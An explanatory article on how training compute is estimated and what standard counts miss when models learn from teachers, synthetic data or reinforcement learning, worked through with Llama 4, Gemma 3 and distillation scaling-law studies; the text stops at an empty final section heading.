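# Counting the compute behind distilled models, synthetic training data and reinforcement learning

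## How training compute is counted and what the count can miss

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic that goes into making a machine-learning model. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication. Language models made with more compute have generally predicted text better, so compute is a rough proxy for capability. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) call it the best proxy available before a model's release. The European Union's AI Act attaches extra duties to models above 10^25 FLOP.

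Developers often don't disclose how much compute they used to train a model, so outsiders estimate it, usually from the model's size and the amount of text it was trained on. This works well for a model trained on human-written text without the use of other models. For many recent models, the estimate leaves out some of the compute involved. A larger model may have supplied their training targets, other models may have written part of their training text, and in reinforcement learning a model generates a large number of practice attempts before learning from them.

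### From parameters and tokens to FLOP

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in the text, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. Training compares those probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters to make that token slightly more likely.

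Training compute can be estimated roughly from the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D. In the forward pass, where the model computes its probabilities, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so the model uses 2N FLOP per token. The backward pass uses about 2N to carry the error signal back through the layers and another 2N to work out the adjustment for each parameter. The total is 6N per token, which gives the 6ND rule: training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP. A token that the model reads in two passes over the data counts twice. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for any given token, N is the number of active parameters.

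The 6ND rule ignores some computation, chiefly the part of the attention mechanism that grows with the length of the text. This hardly matters for ordinary lengths. Erben and colleagues checked the rule on Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, and got 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from 6ND and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation. They would want a finer formula if training moved mainly to texts of 100,000 tokens or more.

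The other common method estimates compute from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed, and utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the job achieved. *Estimation*, the research organisation Epoch AI's guide for its database of more than 3,700 models, puts typical utilisation for large training runs at 30–50%; Erben and colleagues give 20–60%. Epoch AI's *Records*, which defines the database's fields, uses Llama 2 70B as its running example and estimates the model's training compute both ways. Meta reported 1,720,320 hours on Nvidia A100 chips. At a peak of about 312 trillion operations a second and 40% utilisation, that makes 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP. The 6ND rule, with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, gives 8.4 × 10^23. These two estimates are slightly closer than usual. Across 23 models with enough published detail for both methods,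 Erben and colleagues found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average.

That agreement can mislead, because the methods don't cover the same things. Chip-hours include everything that ran on those chips, whether or not it updated the model, and no one can separate the parts from the total alone. They exclude anything that ran elsewhere, such as on the servers of a company whose model the developer queried over the internet. 6ND includes only what the estimator puts into N and D. The two methods should nearly agree for a model that learned without a teacher on one cluster, but for a model with a teacher they may differ for reasons other than measurement error.

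When a developer publishes neither kind of detail, Epoch AI sometimes estimates compute from benchmark scores, guided by models of known compute. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP*, a list from mid-2025, reports that these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average when checked against known models. Distillation can also distort them. If a teacher raised the student's scores, the estimate will be too high for the student's own training, and there is no reason to expect the excess to match the compute used for the teacher.

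### What an open-weight release supplies

An outsider can count the parameters (N) of an open-weight model, including the active N of a mixture-of-experts model, from the published files and the accompanying description of the architecture. The files don't reveal the number of training tokens (D), because a model has the same number of parameters after 2 trillion tokens as after 20 trillion. They also don't record chip-hours, whether a teacher model was used, how large it was, or which model wrote the training text. For this information, an outsider depends on a technical report, if there is one.

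Epoch AI's database gives a rough idea of how often the information needed to count training compute is missing. Of 3,731 open and closed models, 64% have a parameter count, 38% have a figure for training compute, 23% have a chip count, and 2% have a figure for utilisation in the stricter sense, which leaves out wasted work.

### Learning from a teacher

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, which is usually larger. It is used to produce a small model that performs well and takes little compute to run. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) presents it as a way to match small models trained on many trillions of tokens while using less training compute. Whether it uses less depends a good deal on how much of the teacher's compute is counted toward the student.

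In logit distillation, the teacher and student read the same text. At each position, the teacher produces probabilities for the possible next tokens, and the student is trained to bring its own probabilities closer to the teacher's. Ordinary text gives only one correct token per position, whereas the teacher's probabilities also show the student which other continuations were plausible and by how much. Developers can combine the two. According to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), Meta trained Llama 4 Maverick on a weighted combination of actual next tokens and a larger model's probabilities. The teacher's parameters stay fixed, so it needs no backward pass and uses 2 FLOP per parameter for every token it scores.

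In text distillation, the student trains on text generated by the teacher, as it would on any other text. This doesn't require the teacher's probabilities, so it works with a model that is available only as a paid service. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (Haffoudhi, Suchanek and Holzenberger, 2026) shows that if the student keeps only the tokens the teacher chose, the objective for distilling from probabilities reduces to ordinary next-token training. In text distillation, the teacher uses about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token it reads or writes.

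Some of the text a teacher model generates is never used to train the student. Haffoudhi and colleagues, who were training small models to decide which person, place or thing a name in a text refers to, generated ten answers per problem and kept the correct ones for training. A wrong answer takes as much compute to generate as a right one of the same length. But their published formula seems to count the teacher's compute only for tokens that reach the student's training pass, so even this unusually careful account leaves out the rejected answers.

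In on-policy distillation, the student, rather than the teacher, writes the text. The teacher scores each token, so the student gets feedback on its own mistakes. This adds 2 FLOP per student parameter per token for the writing and 2 FLOP per teacher parameter per token for the scoring.

### Training text that models write

Synthetic data is training text that a model generated or rewrote, such as invented textbook chapters or web pages reworded in cleaner prose. It overlaps with text distillation, and the two differ mostly in purpose. Developers use distillation to make a student model behave like a particular teacher, and synthetic data to get a better training corpus. The model that generates synthetic data may be larger or smaller than the new model, or an earlier version of it.

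The generator uses 2 FLOP per parameter on every token it processes, and a rewriting job has to process the source text as well as the new version. The 6ND figure for the new model leaves this compute out, because a token adds the same amount to D whether a person or a model wrote it. The compute is also hard to assign to a single model, since a developer can generate a corpus once and train many models on it. Another company may have generated the data, in which case neither the new model's parameter count nor its developer's chip-hours reflect that compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists training on synthetic data among the ways in which laboratories with little compute can draw on the models of laboratories with a lot.

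### Learning from attempts

Reinforcement learning replaces the target text with a score. The model writes a complete attempt at a task, called a rollout, and a checker grades it, perhaps by comparing the answer with a known solution. An update then makes the tokens of good attempts more likely and those of bad attempts less likely.

Haffoudhi and colleagues used GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning in which the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, here 16. Each attempt earns a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. An attempt's advantage, which sets the direction and strength of the update, is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the group, even though generating the attempts used compute. To limit this waste,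 the researchers first dropped problems that the model nearly always or nearly never solved, but identifying those problems also requires generating attempts.

For a model with N parameters, generating a token takes 2N floating-point operations and training on it takes 6N. If every token of every rollout goes into one update, generation adds about a third to a count that includes only training. In real runs, discarded rollouts can raise that fraction, while long prompts can lower it because the model can process a prompt once for a whole group of rollouts but trains on it with every rollout.

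Generating training data sometimes takes far more compute than learning from it. AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, searched through possible continuations before each move. Erben and colleagues estimate that this search took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP per move, while training on the move afterwards took 10^11, so generation took about 540 times as much compute as learning. This ratio can't be applied to language models, which don't usually search this way, but it shows that nothing about reinforcement learning limits generation, which a count can miss, to a small share of the compute.

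### The general formula, with an example

Put together, the compute behind a model is:

C = 6 × (student size) × (tokens trained on) + 2 × (teacher size) × (tokens scored) + 2 × (generator size) × (tokens generated) + (the teacher's own training)

Model sizes are in active parameters. A run with several teachers or generators needs a separate term for each. If a teacher generates text but doesn't score any, its compute counts only under generation. Haffoudhi and colleagues use the first three terms for their own models and leave out the compute used to train the teacher.

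Their results show how much leaving out the teacher's training compute can matter. Their 1.7-billion-parameter model took 0.79 × 10^18 FLOP to train on a teacher's text and 5.53 × 10^18 FLOP to train with reinforcement learning, so distillation appears to need a seventh of the compute. At 0.6 billion parameters the order flips, with 0.67 × 10^18 FLOP for distillation and 0.15 × 10^18 FLOP for reinforcement learning. Only distillation needed a capable teacher to exist already, and including any realistic figure for training a teacher with 26 or 30 billion total parameters would make distillation at 1.7 billion parameters take several orders of magnitude more compute than reinforcement learning.

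A made-up case at the scale of a commercial small model shows which terms matter. Take a student with 3 billion parameters that trains on 2 trillion tokens:

6 × (3 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP

This is what an outsider would estimate, given N and D. Now suppose that a 30-billion-parameter teacher scored every one of those tokens:

2 × (30 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP

The scoring alone costs more than three times as much as the student's training. Before that, the teacher had itself trained on 15 trillion tokens:

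6 × (30 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP

The student generated nothing, so that term is zero. The total is about 2.86 × 10^24 FLOP, 79 times the visible figure, and about 95% of it comes from training the teacher.

The multiple depends only on ratios. If the teacher is r times the size of the student and trained on t times as many tokens, and it scores everything the student reads, the total compute is (1 + r/3 + r × t) times that of the student's own training. Here r is 10 and t is 7.5, which gives 1 for the student's training, 3.3 for the scoring and 75 for the teacher's training. Scoring takes more compute than the student's training when the teacher is more than three times as large. It matches the teacher's training only if the student reads three times as many tokens as the teacher did, which would be 45 trillion in this example. So for most plausible pairs, the main question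 is whether to count the teacher's training.

### Five ways to count

There is no settled answer to which activities count toward the total. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) treats the question as open and proposes seven principles meant to be practical, hard to game, and unlikely to discourage developers from managing risks. Five conventions cover most of the possibilities.

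| Convention | What it counts | The 3-billion-parameter student | Multiple |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight-update count | Only the forward and backward passes that update the released model's weights | 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP | 1 |
| Generation-inclusive count | The weight-update count plus the compute that produced targets, synthetic data and rollouts for the model | 1.56 × 10^23 FLOP | 4.3 |
| Lineage count | The generation-inclusive count plus the full training compute of every teacher | 2.86 × 10^24 FLOP | 79 |
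| Shared-cost count | A lineage count that charges each student only part of its teacher's training compute (here a tenth) | 4.26 × 10^23 FLOP | 12 |
| Project count | All the compute a developer spent on the project, including experiments and discarded runs | Depends on the developer's records | – |

The lineage count and the shared count treat a teacher with several students differently. If the 30-billion-parameter teacher has ten students, a lineage count adds the full 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP of its training to each student's total. This makes sense for measuring the compute needed to produce one student, but summing the ten totals counts the teacher's training ten times. A shared count avoids this by dividing the teacher's training compute among the students. However, an eleventh student would then lower the figure for the first ten, even long after their release, and there is no obvious number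 to divide by if the teacher also serves paying customers.

The project count is the broadest, but outsiders can rarely attempt it for a whole project. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) makes a partial attempt by cataloguing 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimating the FLOP used to develop each. Much of this kind of work also benefits later models, including other companies' models, so the divisor problem recurs and is worse here.

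### What Epoch AI's database records

Epoch AI's database comes closest to counting the compute used to update a model's weights. Its *Estimation* guide defines training compute as the total for a model, including pretraining (the long first phase on general text) and the compute for any pretrained base model that the developer used as a component. Fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows, has a separate column. But the *Records* guide describes the training compute field as "pretrain + finetune", so it isn't quite clear whether the total includes fine-tuning. For older models, including it usually made little difference.

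Whether a training compute figure includes reinforcement learning rollouts depends on how it was estimated. Estimators can work from chip-hours or from the updates to the weights. An estimate from updates leaves rollouts out, while one from chip-hours includes them if they ran on the same machines and the developer's reported hours cover them. The same column could therefore list two models with similar reinforcement learning whose compute was counted differently.

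The *Estimation* guide has no rule for teachers or generated data. The database has fields for a base model and for fine-tuning compute, but none for a teacher or the source of synthetic text, and Epoch AI's *Changelog*, whose latest entry dates from July 2025, records no such addition. A model's count therefore includes compute inherited through weights but not through outputs. Fine-tuning the example's 30-billion-parameter teacher would add its 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP to the new model's count, whereas training the small student on the teacher's probabilities would give a count of 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP. There is a case for the distinction, because a base model's parameters become part of the new model, while a teacher's outputs work more like training data, and the effort behind human writing isn't counted either. Still, the example's count is off by a factor of 79, while "Speculative", the loosest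 uncertainty grade in Epoch AI's *AI Models*, allows for an error of about a factor of 30 in either direction.

Estimators could add a teacher's compute by hand, since entries have free-text notes. But in Epoch AI's list of 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, only one of the short justifications addresses whether there was a teacher. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Epoch AI quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, denying that its training involved "a larger or more expensive model". That rules out a larger teacher, so there was no such compute to add. Epoch AI judges OpenAI's o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini likely to fall below 10^25 FLOP because they are small. This reasoning is sound for a weight-update count but would not settle a lineage count if larger models taught them. The list also includes Llama 4 Behemoth, at a preliminary 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, but not Llama 4 Maverick and Scout, the models for which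 Meta presented Behemoth as the teacher.

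## Llama 4 and Gemma 3: small models trained on the outputs of unreleased teachers

Meta announced three Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025 and released two of them, Scout and Maverick. Each uses 17 billion parameters per token, out of 109 billion for Scout and 400 billion for Maverick. The third, Behemoth, is the teacher. It has 288 billion active parameters out of nearly two trillion, and was still training at the time. Google had released Gemma 3 a month earlier, a family of four small models that also learned from a larger one. Because Meta disclosed its teacher's size and Google didn't, an outsider can roughly estimate most of the compute behind Llama 4 but has to guess at most of the compute behind Gemma 3.

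### The Llama 4 models in FLOP

The parameter counts come from Meta's announcement, also titled *The Llama 4 Herd*. The token counts for the released models come from Meta's model card. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, a university assessment of the company's disclosures, quotes the card's figures as about 22 trillion tokens for Maverick and about 40 trillion for Scout. The usual figure for Behemoth is 30 trillion.

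| Computation | Arithmetic | FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maverick's own training | 6 × 17 billion × 22 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 |
| Scout's own training | 6 × 17 billion × 40 trillion | 4.1 × 10^24 |
| Behemoth scoring all of Maverick's tokens | 2 × 288 billion × 22 trillion | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| Behemoth scoring all of Scout's tokens | 2 × 288 billion × 40 trillion | 2.3 × 10^25 |
| Behemoth's own training | 6 × 288 billion × 30 trillion | 5.2 × 10^25 |

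For either student, scoring every token would take 5.6 times as much compute as training the model. Training Behemoth itself took about 23 times as much compute as training Maverick.

The least certain input is the 30 trillion training tokens, because Meta doesn't say how many Behemoth trained on. Its announcement describes the speed of Behemoth's pretraining and, in the next sentence, puts the "overall data mixture" at more than 30 trillion tokens. The placement suggests that the figure applies to Behemoth, and *llama 4*, Lockwood's page of technical notes, uses it that way, but neither released model trained on 30 trillion. A commenter in the forum thread *Meta releases Llama-4 herd of models* also arrived at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, but worked from the same announcement, so the agreement isn't much of a check. If Behemoth trained on only as many tokens as Maverick, its total falls to 3.8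 × 10^25. If it trained on as many as Scout, the total rises to 6.9 × 10^25. Across that range, training Behemoth took between 17 and 31 times as much compute as training Maverick.

Meta also reported chip-hours: 2.38 million on Nvidia H100s for Maverick and 5.0 million for Scout. These almost certainly exclude the time Behemoth spent scoring text, though in principle they could include it. Meta says that Behemoth's pretraining ran at 390 trillion operations a second per chip. At that speed, Maverick's hours come to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP and Scout's to 7.0 × 10^24, which is 1.5 and 1.7 times their 6ND figures and only a little more than the usual disagreement between the two methods. Scoring all of Maverick's tokens would have taken about 9 million chip-hours, nearly four times Maverick's reported total. So the hardware method, like 6ND, leaves out the teacher's compute. The "cumulative" total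 on Meta's card, 7.38 million chip-hours, is just Scout plus Maverick. It also excludes Behemoth's own training, which at 30 trillion tokens would have needed about 37 million chip-hours, or 48 days on 32,000 chips.

Those hours cover only pretraining. Afterwards, Meta had Llama models judge the fine-tuning data and threw out more than half of it as too easy. It then ran reinforcement learning on Maverick, alternating between training the model and using it to pick out prompts of medium or high difficulty. For Behemoth, Meta discarded 95% of the fine-tuning data and chose hard prompts by checking how often the model solved each one over repeated attempts. Meta didn't disclose how much compute any of these steps took. According to Stanford CRFM, Meta also hasn't disclosed the sources of any synthetic data.

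### What became of Behemoth

Meta seems never to have released Behemoth. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that the company released no language models, including Behemoth, for a year after Llama 4. Its next model was Muse Spark, in April 2026, which Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) describes as a closed model and a pivot away from open releases. Meta returned to open models that August, but with a much smaller one (SiliconANGLE, *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters*, 2026). Lockwood writes that Meta abandoned Behemoth because it performed poorly. That account is second-hand and hard to reconcile with Meta's claim that Behemoth beat GPT-4.5 on several science and mathematics benchmarks.

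Because Behemoth's weights are unreleased, nobody outside Meta can verify its 288 billion active parameters, whereas anyone can check Maverick's 17 billion in the released files. It also isn't clear that Behemoth's training run ever finished. Meta released Maverick in April 2025 while Behemoth was still training, so the rest of Behemoth's training can't have contributed to Maverick. If 30 trillion tokens was the plan for the whole run, then 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP is an upper bound on the teacher training behind Maverick at its release, and the true figure could be much lower.

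### Codistillation

In ordinary logit distillation, the developer runs a finished teacher over the training text only to produce targets for the student. Meta instead trained Maverick with what it calls codistillation, in which Behemoth produced most of the targets during its own pretraining.

This works because Behemoth's own training already produced next-token probabilities for every passage it read. Normally they would go to waste after the weight update, but Meta could use them a second time, as targets for Maverick on the same passage. Meta writes that this "amortizes" the cost of the forward passes for the majority of the student's training data. For new data that it added to the student's training, it ran Behemoth separately to make the targets. (Meta hasn't published the mechanics, such as whether it stored the probabilities or passed them straight to the student.)

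One drawback is that the student learns partly from a teacher that hasn't finished training. Meta trained Maverick on a loss that shifted the weight between the teacher's probabilities and the actual next tokens as training went on. That could address the problem, though Meta doesn't give this as its reason.

Meta's method for Scout is less clear. The announcement credits distillation from Behemoth for both models, and the independent survey *The Llama 4 Herd* treats Behemoth as the teacher of both. But Meta's technical description of codistillation names only Maverick. The compute spent on scoring for Scout could therefore be anywhere from almost nothing to the full 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

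### A cost with two owners

Economists call a cost joint when one outlay yields two products. A farmer who feeds a sheep gets both wool and mutton, and no measurement can show how much of the feed went into the wool. Behemoth's shared forward passes were similarly used both to train Behemoth and to distill Maverick, and neither use changed how much compute the other needed.

Meta says only that the shared passes covered a majority of Maverick's data. If they covered 80%, about 1.0 × 10^25 of the 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP of scoring would be shared and 2.5 × 10^24 would be extra.

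The extra passes belong to Maverick in any count that includes the generation of targets, because they didn't change any of Behemoth's weights and Meta would have had no reason to run them without a student. At 80% sharing, they more than double Maverick's total, from 2.2 × 10^24 to 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP. If the shared portion were barely more than half, the extra passes alone could reach 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly three times Maverick's own training. At 90%, they would be 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

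There is no single correct way to decide how much of the shared passes' compute to count toward Maverick. Cancelling Maverick would have saved none of those passes, which suggests counting nothing. But if Meta had wanted only Maverick, it would still have needed all of them, along with the rest of Behemoth's training, which suggests counting everything. Both statements are true, but they answer different questions, and any split in between, whether by tokens, number of students or some measure of benefit, is a convention.

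The general formula gives 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP for Maverick when all of the teacher's scoring and training is included. This total counts the shared passes twice, because they are already part of Behemoth's training. Counting them once, again at 80% sharing, gives 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The error is about 10^25 FLOP, more than four times the compute used for Maverick's own training.

Codistillation also makes the count depend on scheduling. If Meta had finished training Behemoth first and then run it over the same 22 trillion tokens, all the scoring compute would count toward Maverick. Part of that difference is a real saving, since Meta avoided repeating about 10^25 FLOP. The rest comes from how the compute is assigned. Maverick's targets still depended on forward passes through a 288-billion-parameter model, and a count that assigns Maverick only the extra passes omits most of them.

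### Gemma 3: a known method and an unknown teacher

Google trained all four Gemma 3 models by distillation. The Gemma Team's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the token count for each size, so the students' own training is easy to work out:

| Model | Tokens | Own training (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 1B | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10^22 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 trillion | 9.6 × 10^22 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12 trillion | 8.6 × 10^23 |
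| Gemma 3 27B | 14 trillion | 2.3 × 10^24 |

The largest model's estimated training compute is almost equal to Maverick's. Outsiders can't check these figures against the hardware because Google lists the number of chips (6,144 for the 27B model) but not how long they ran.

Google describes the method in some detail. Gemma 3 follows the recipe of its predecessor, and *Gemma 2* (2024) gives the quantity that training minimises at each position in the text:

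−Σ P_T(x) × log P_S(x)

Here x runs over the possible next tokens, P_T is the teacher's probability for each one and P_S is the student's. The sum is smallest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. Gemma 3 has a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, and storing all their probabilities at every position would take a lot of space. So Google samples 256 tokens per position, favouring those to which the teacher gives higher probabilities, sets the probabilities of all the others to zero, and rescales the remaining 256 to add up to one.

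Sampling cuts the data that Google has to store or move by a factor of about a thousand. It does little to reduce the teacher's computation, because the teacher has to complete its forward pass to produce the probabilities that Google samples from.

Google doesn't name Gemma 3's teacher or give its parameter count. A Gemini model is a reasonable guess, because Gemma 3 uses the same tokenizer as Gemini 2.0, Google's commercial model family of the time, and distilling from probabilities is simplest when teacher and student share a vocabulary. That guess doesn't help much in estimating the teacher's compute, since Google leaves the Gemini models' parameter counts blank in its comparison table.

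Google also tested the effect of teacher size by training a student with a small teacher and with a large one, for various lengths of time. The small teacher was better for short training runs and the large one for long runs. Gemma 3's production runs were long, which is some reason to think Google chose a large teacher for them. But *Gemma 3 Technical Report* doesn't give the sizes of these two teachers either, and the comparison doesn't count the compute each one took. Other researchers have directly measured how much compute teachers take.

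We can only assume sizes for the teacher, as the table below does for the 27B model. We chose the sizes only to cover a wide range. The table also assumes that the teacher trained on 14 trillion tokens, as the student did, and that the teacher scored all of the student's tokens in separate passes.

| Assumed teacher (active parameters) | Scoring (FLOP) | Teacher's training (FLOP) | Total with the student | Multiple of the student's own training |
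| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 billion | 2.8 × 10^24 | 8.4 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 6 |
| 300 billion | 8.4 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 16 |
| 1 trillion | 2.8 × 10^25 | 8.4 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 50 |

The total varies by a factor of more than eight across these guesses, and Google has published nothing that rules any of them out. If Google codistilled, as Meta did, the training column would already include most of the compute in the scoring column.

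The multiples are far larger for the smallest model. If a 300-billion-parameter teacher scored the 1B model's 2 trillion tokens, the scoring would use 100 times as much compute as training the student, and training the teacher would use about 2,100 times as much. But all four models may have had the same teacher, which raises the joint-cost problem again in another form. Scoring each student's tokens separately would mean scoring 32 trillion tokens. If the smaller models trained on subsets of the 27B model's text, Google could have scored 14 trillion tokens once and used the results for all four models.

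The table leaves out two other uses of compute. After pretraining, Google distilled the models again, from "a large IT teacher" (one already tuned to follow instructions), and then used reinforcement learning. It doesn't identify that teacher or give a token count for this phase. The models that accept images also rely on a separate vision encoder. Google ran every image through the encoder in advance, which it correctly says added no compute to the training of the language models, but that step still used compute.

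### Gemma 4

The Gemma Team's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) discloses less than the Gemma 3 report. Google describes the pretraining as similar to Gemma 3's, which implies distillation, but doesn't name a teacher or give its size. The report also omits the token counts. Kili Technology, a data-labelling company, points out that Gemma 4 is the first Gemma generation without them, and that a revision on 24 July 2026 didn't add them.

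Google hasn't published enough to estimate even the student's own training compute for Gemma 4. The largest model has 31 billion parameters, so each trillion training tokens would add about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, but Google hasn't said how many tokens it used. It says it trained that model on 10,240 chips, but not for how long.

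## Two studies that charge the student for its teacher

Meta's and Google's reports don't give the compute their small models would have needed without a teacher. Two research groups made this comparison at a smaller scale, where they controlled the teacher, the student and an ordinary training run for comparison. One group, mostly at Apple, compared pretraining runs in FLOP. The other measured the electricity used in fine-tuning. In both studies, distillation beat ordinary training only if the researchers left out some of the teacher's compute or spread it over several students.

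### Apple's scaling law

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from the resources that went into it. Loss here is cross-entropy, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. *Distillation Scaling Laws* gives such a law for students trained by logit distillation.

The researchers trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters, on anything from a few billion to 512 billion tokens of English web text. In one set of experiments they took six fixed teachers and varied the size and training length of the students. In another they took four fixed students and varied the teachers. The students learned only from the teacher's probabilities, without the actual next tokens as extra targets. The fitted law is:

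L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c0) × [1 + (L_T / (d1 × L_alone))^(1/f1)]^(−c1 × f1) × (A / N_S^α + B / D_S^β)^γ

L_S is the student's loss, L_T is the teacher's, and L_alone is the loss the student would have reached by ordinary training on the same number of tokens. N_S is the student's size, D_S is the number of tokens it trained on, and the remaining letters are fitted constants. The last bracket shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more tokens, bringing its loss closer to the teacher's. The law matched the experiments to within about 1%, including some stronger models that the researchers left out of the fit.

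The teacher's size and training tokens don't appear in the formula, because they affect the student only through the teacher's loss. A small teacher trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly can have the same loss, and the formula then predicts equally good students, even though the two teachers may have taken very different amounts of compute to train.

### Four ways to charge for the teacher

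The researchers count compute with a formula that has two switches, a and b:

C = 3F(N_S) × D_S + F(N_T) × (a × D_S + b × 3D_T)

F(N) is the compute for one forward pass on one token, N_T is the teacher's size and D_T is the number of tokens the teacher trained on. Setting a to 1 includes the teacher's scoring of the student's text, and setting b to 1 includes the teacher's own pretraining. With F(N) = 2N, this is the general formula from the first section without the term for generated text. (The researchers use a slightly more detailed F, because attention takes a noticeable share of the compute in very small models.)

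The table applies the four combinations to the earlier made-up example, a 3-billion-parameter student with a 30-billion-parameter teacher. The last column gives the study's general result for each scenario when the researchers chose the best teacher for each budget.

| Scenario | Scoring (a) | Teacher's pretraining (b) | Example's total (FLOP) | Distillation compared with ordinary training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
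| Best case | 0 | 0 | 3.6 × 10^22 | Better, up to a limit |
| Teacher inference | 1 | 0 | 1.56 × 10^23 | Better, up to a limit |
| Teacher pretraining | 0 | 1 | 2.74 × 10^24 | Worse, or equal at very large budgets |
| Teacher pretraining and inference | 1 | 1 | 2.86 × 10^24 | Worse, or equal at very large budgets |

The first scenario matches a weight-update count, the second a generation-inclusive count and the fourth a lineage count. The third includes the teacher's training but not its scoring because it covers a developer who saves the teacher's probabilities while training it, which is close to what Meta did with Behemoth. The switches can also take values between 0 and 1. Setting b to 0.1, for example, would give a shared-cost count, but the researchers compare only 0 and 1.

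Distillation can save a lot of compute when the teacher's training isn't counted. Distilling a 500-million-parameter student to a loss of 2.4 took roughly three quarters of the compute that ordinary training would need, and distilling a 10-billion-parameter student to a loss of 2.2 took roughly half. *Distillation Scaling Laws* gives these figures for the scenario that counts all of the teacher's compute. This must be a mistake, because the paper states in the preceding paragraph that ordinary training is always more efficient when the teacher's pretraining is counted. The figures make sense only for one of the first two scenarios.

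### The two conditions

Distillation therefore saves compute only under two conditions. The first is that the student's compute or token budget stays below a limit that rises with the student's size. A teacher can speed up learning, but it doesn't change what a student of a given size can represent. With enough data, ordinary training reaches the lowest loss possible for that size. A distilled student reaches it only with the best possible teacher and otherwise ends up somewhat worse. Larger students take longer to get near their lowest loss, so a teacher helps them for longer.

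The second condition is that the teacher already exists or will have other uses, such as teaching more students or serving customers. Someone who wants a single small model and has no teacher is better off training it directly. The researchers point out that the opposite result would be strange, since it would mean that fitting the data with two models took less compute than fitting it with one.

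Behemoth is an awkward case for this condition because a public release would have given it another use. If Maverick and Scout were its only lasting products, the law suggests Meta might have done better by putting the compute into those two models, though Meta couldn't have known that when it started.

The best teacher also depends on which compute is counted. If only scoring counts, the best teacher is small and trained on an enormous amount of data, because its training adds nothing to the total. In the researchers' calculation, the teacher trained on the most tokens they allowed, 10^17, more than 3,000 times the 30 trillion usually quoted for Behemoth. If only the teacher's training counts, the best teacher is larger and trains on about 20 tokens per parameter, the usual rule for getting the lowest loss from a training budget. If both count, the best teacher is only slightly larger than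 the student once budgets are large.

A developer who wanted to report a low total would have the same incentive to move compute into the teacher's training if a rule counted scoring but exempted that training, although no real developer would train on 10^17 tokens. Behemoth had 17 times Maverick's active parameters, so Meta clearly wasn't minimising the full total for Maverick alone.

### The capacity gap

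In the Apple experiments, improving the teacher improved the student up to a point, after which it made the student worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap.

In the fitted law, a better teacher has two opposing effects. It lowers the first term, L_T, which is the student's target loss. It also raises the factor that multiplies the last bracket, so the student's loss ends up further above that target. Past some point the second effect is larger. That point depends on the teacher's loss relative to L_alone, so training the same teacher for longer can open the gap, just as using a bigger teacher can.

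The researchers explain the gap with a simplified mathematical model. The teacher can combine m basic functions and the student n, and each has a limit on the total size of its coefficients. As m rises towards n, the student improves. Beyond n, the teacher uses part of its limited total on functions that the student can't represent, which leaves less for the ones it can, and the student's error eventually rises. Small neural networks trained on an artificial puzzle showed the same pattern. Google's finding for Gemma 3, that small teachers suit short training runs, also fits this pattern.

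A count that includes the teacher can't treat the teacher's compute as a fixed multiplier on the student's capability. Doubling the teacher's compute might produce a better student, an equally capable one or a worse one, but a lineage count would double the teacher's part in all three cases.

Two recent papers on reasoning models found something similar with teachers that differ in training rather than size. In *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a 4-billion-parameter teacher for on-policy distillation of a 1.7-billion-parameter student. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the teacher's average score on eight mathematics benchmarks from 57.8% to 61.6%. The student scored 40.0% with the original teacher and 39.4% with the improved one, a drop small enough to be chance. A third teacher, trained to continue the student's half-finished solutions, scored 60.2%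 but produced a student that scored 41.3%. The second and third teachers had the same number of training updates.

*Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two 8-billion-parameter teachers that scored almost the same, 58.98 and 58.92. The second had learned to give shorter answers. The first teacher's student scored 58.96, and the second's scored 56.88. The researchers suspect that a smaller model finds very compressed reasoning hard to reproduce.

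### Energy, stage by stage

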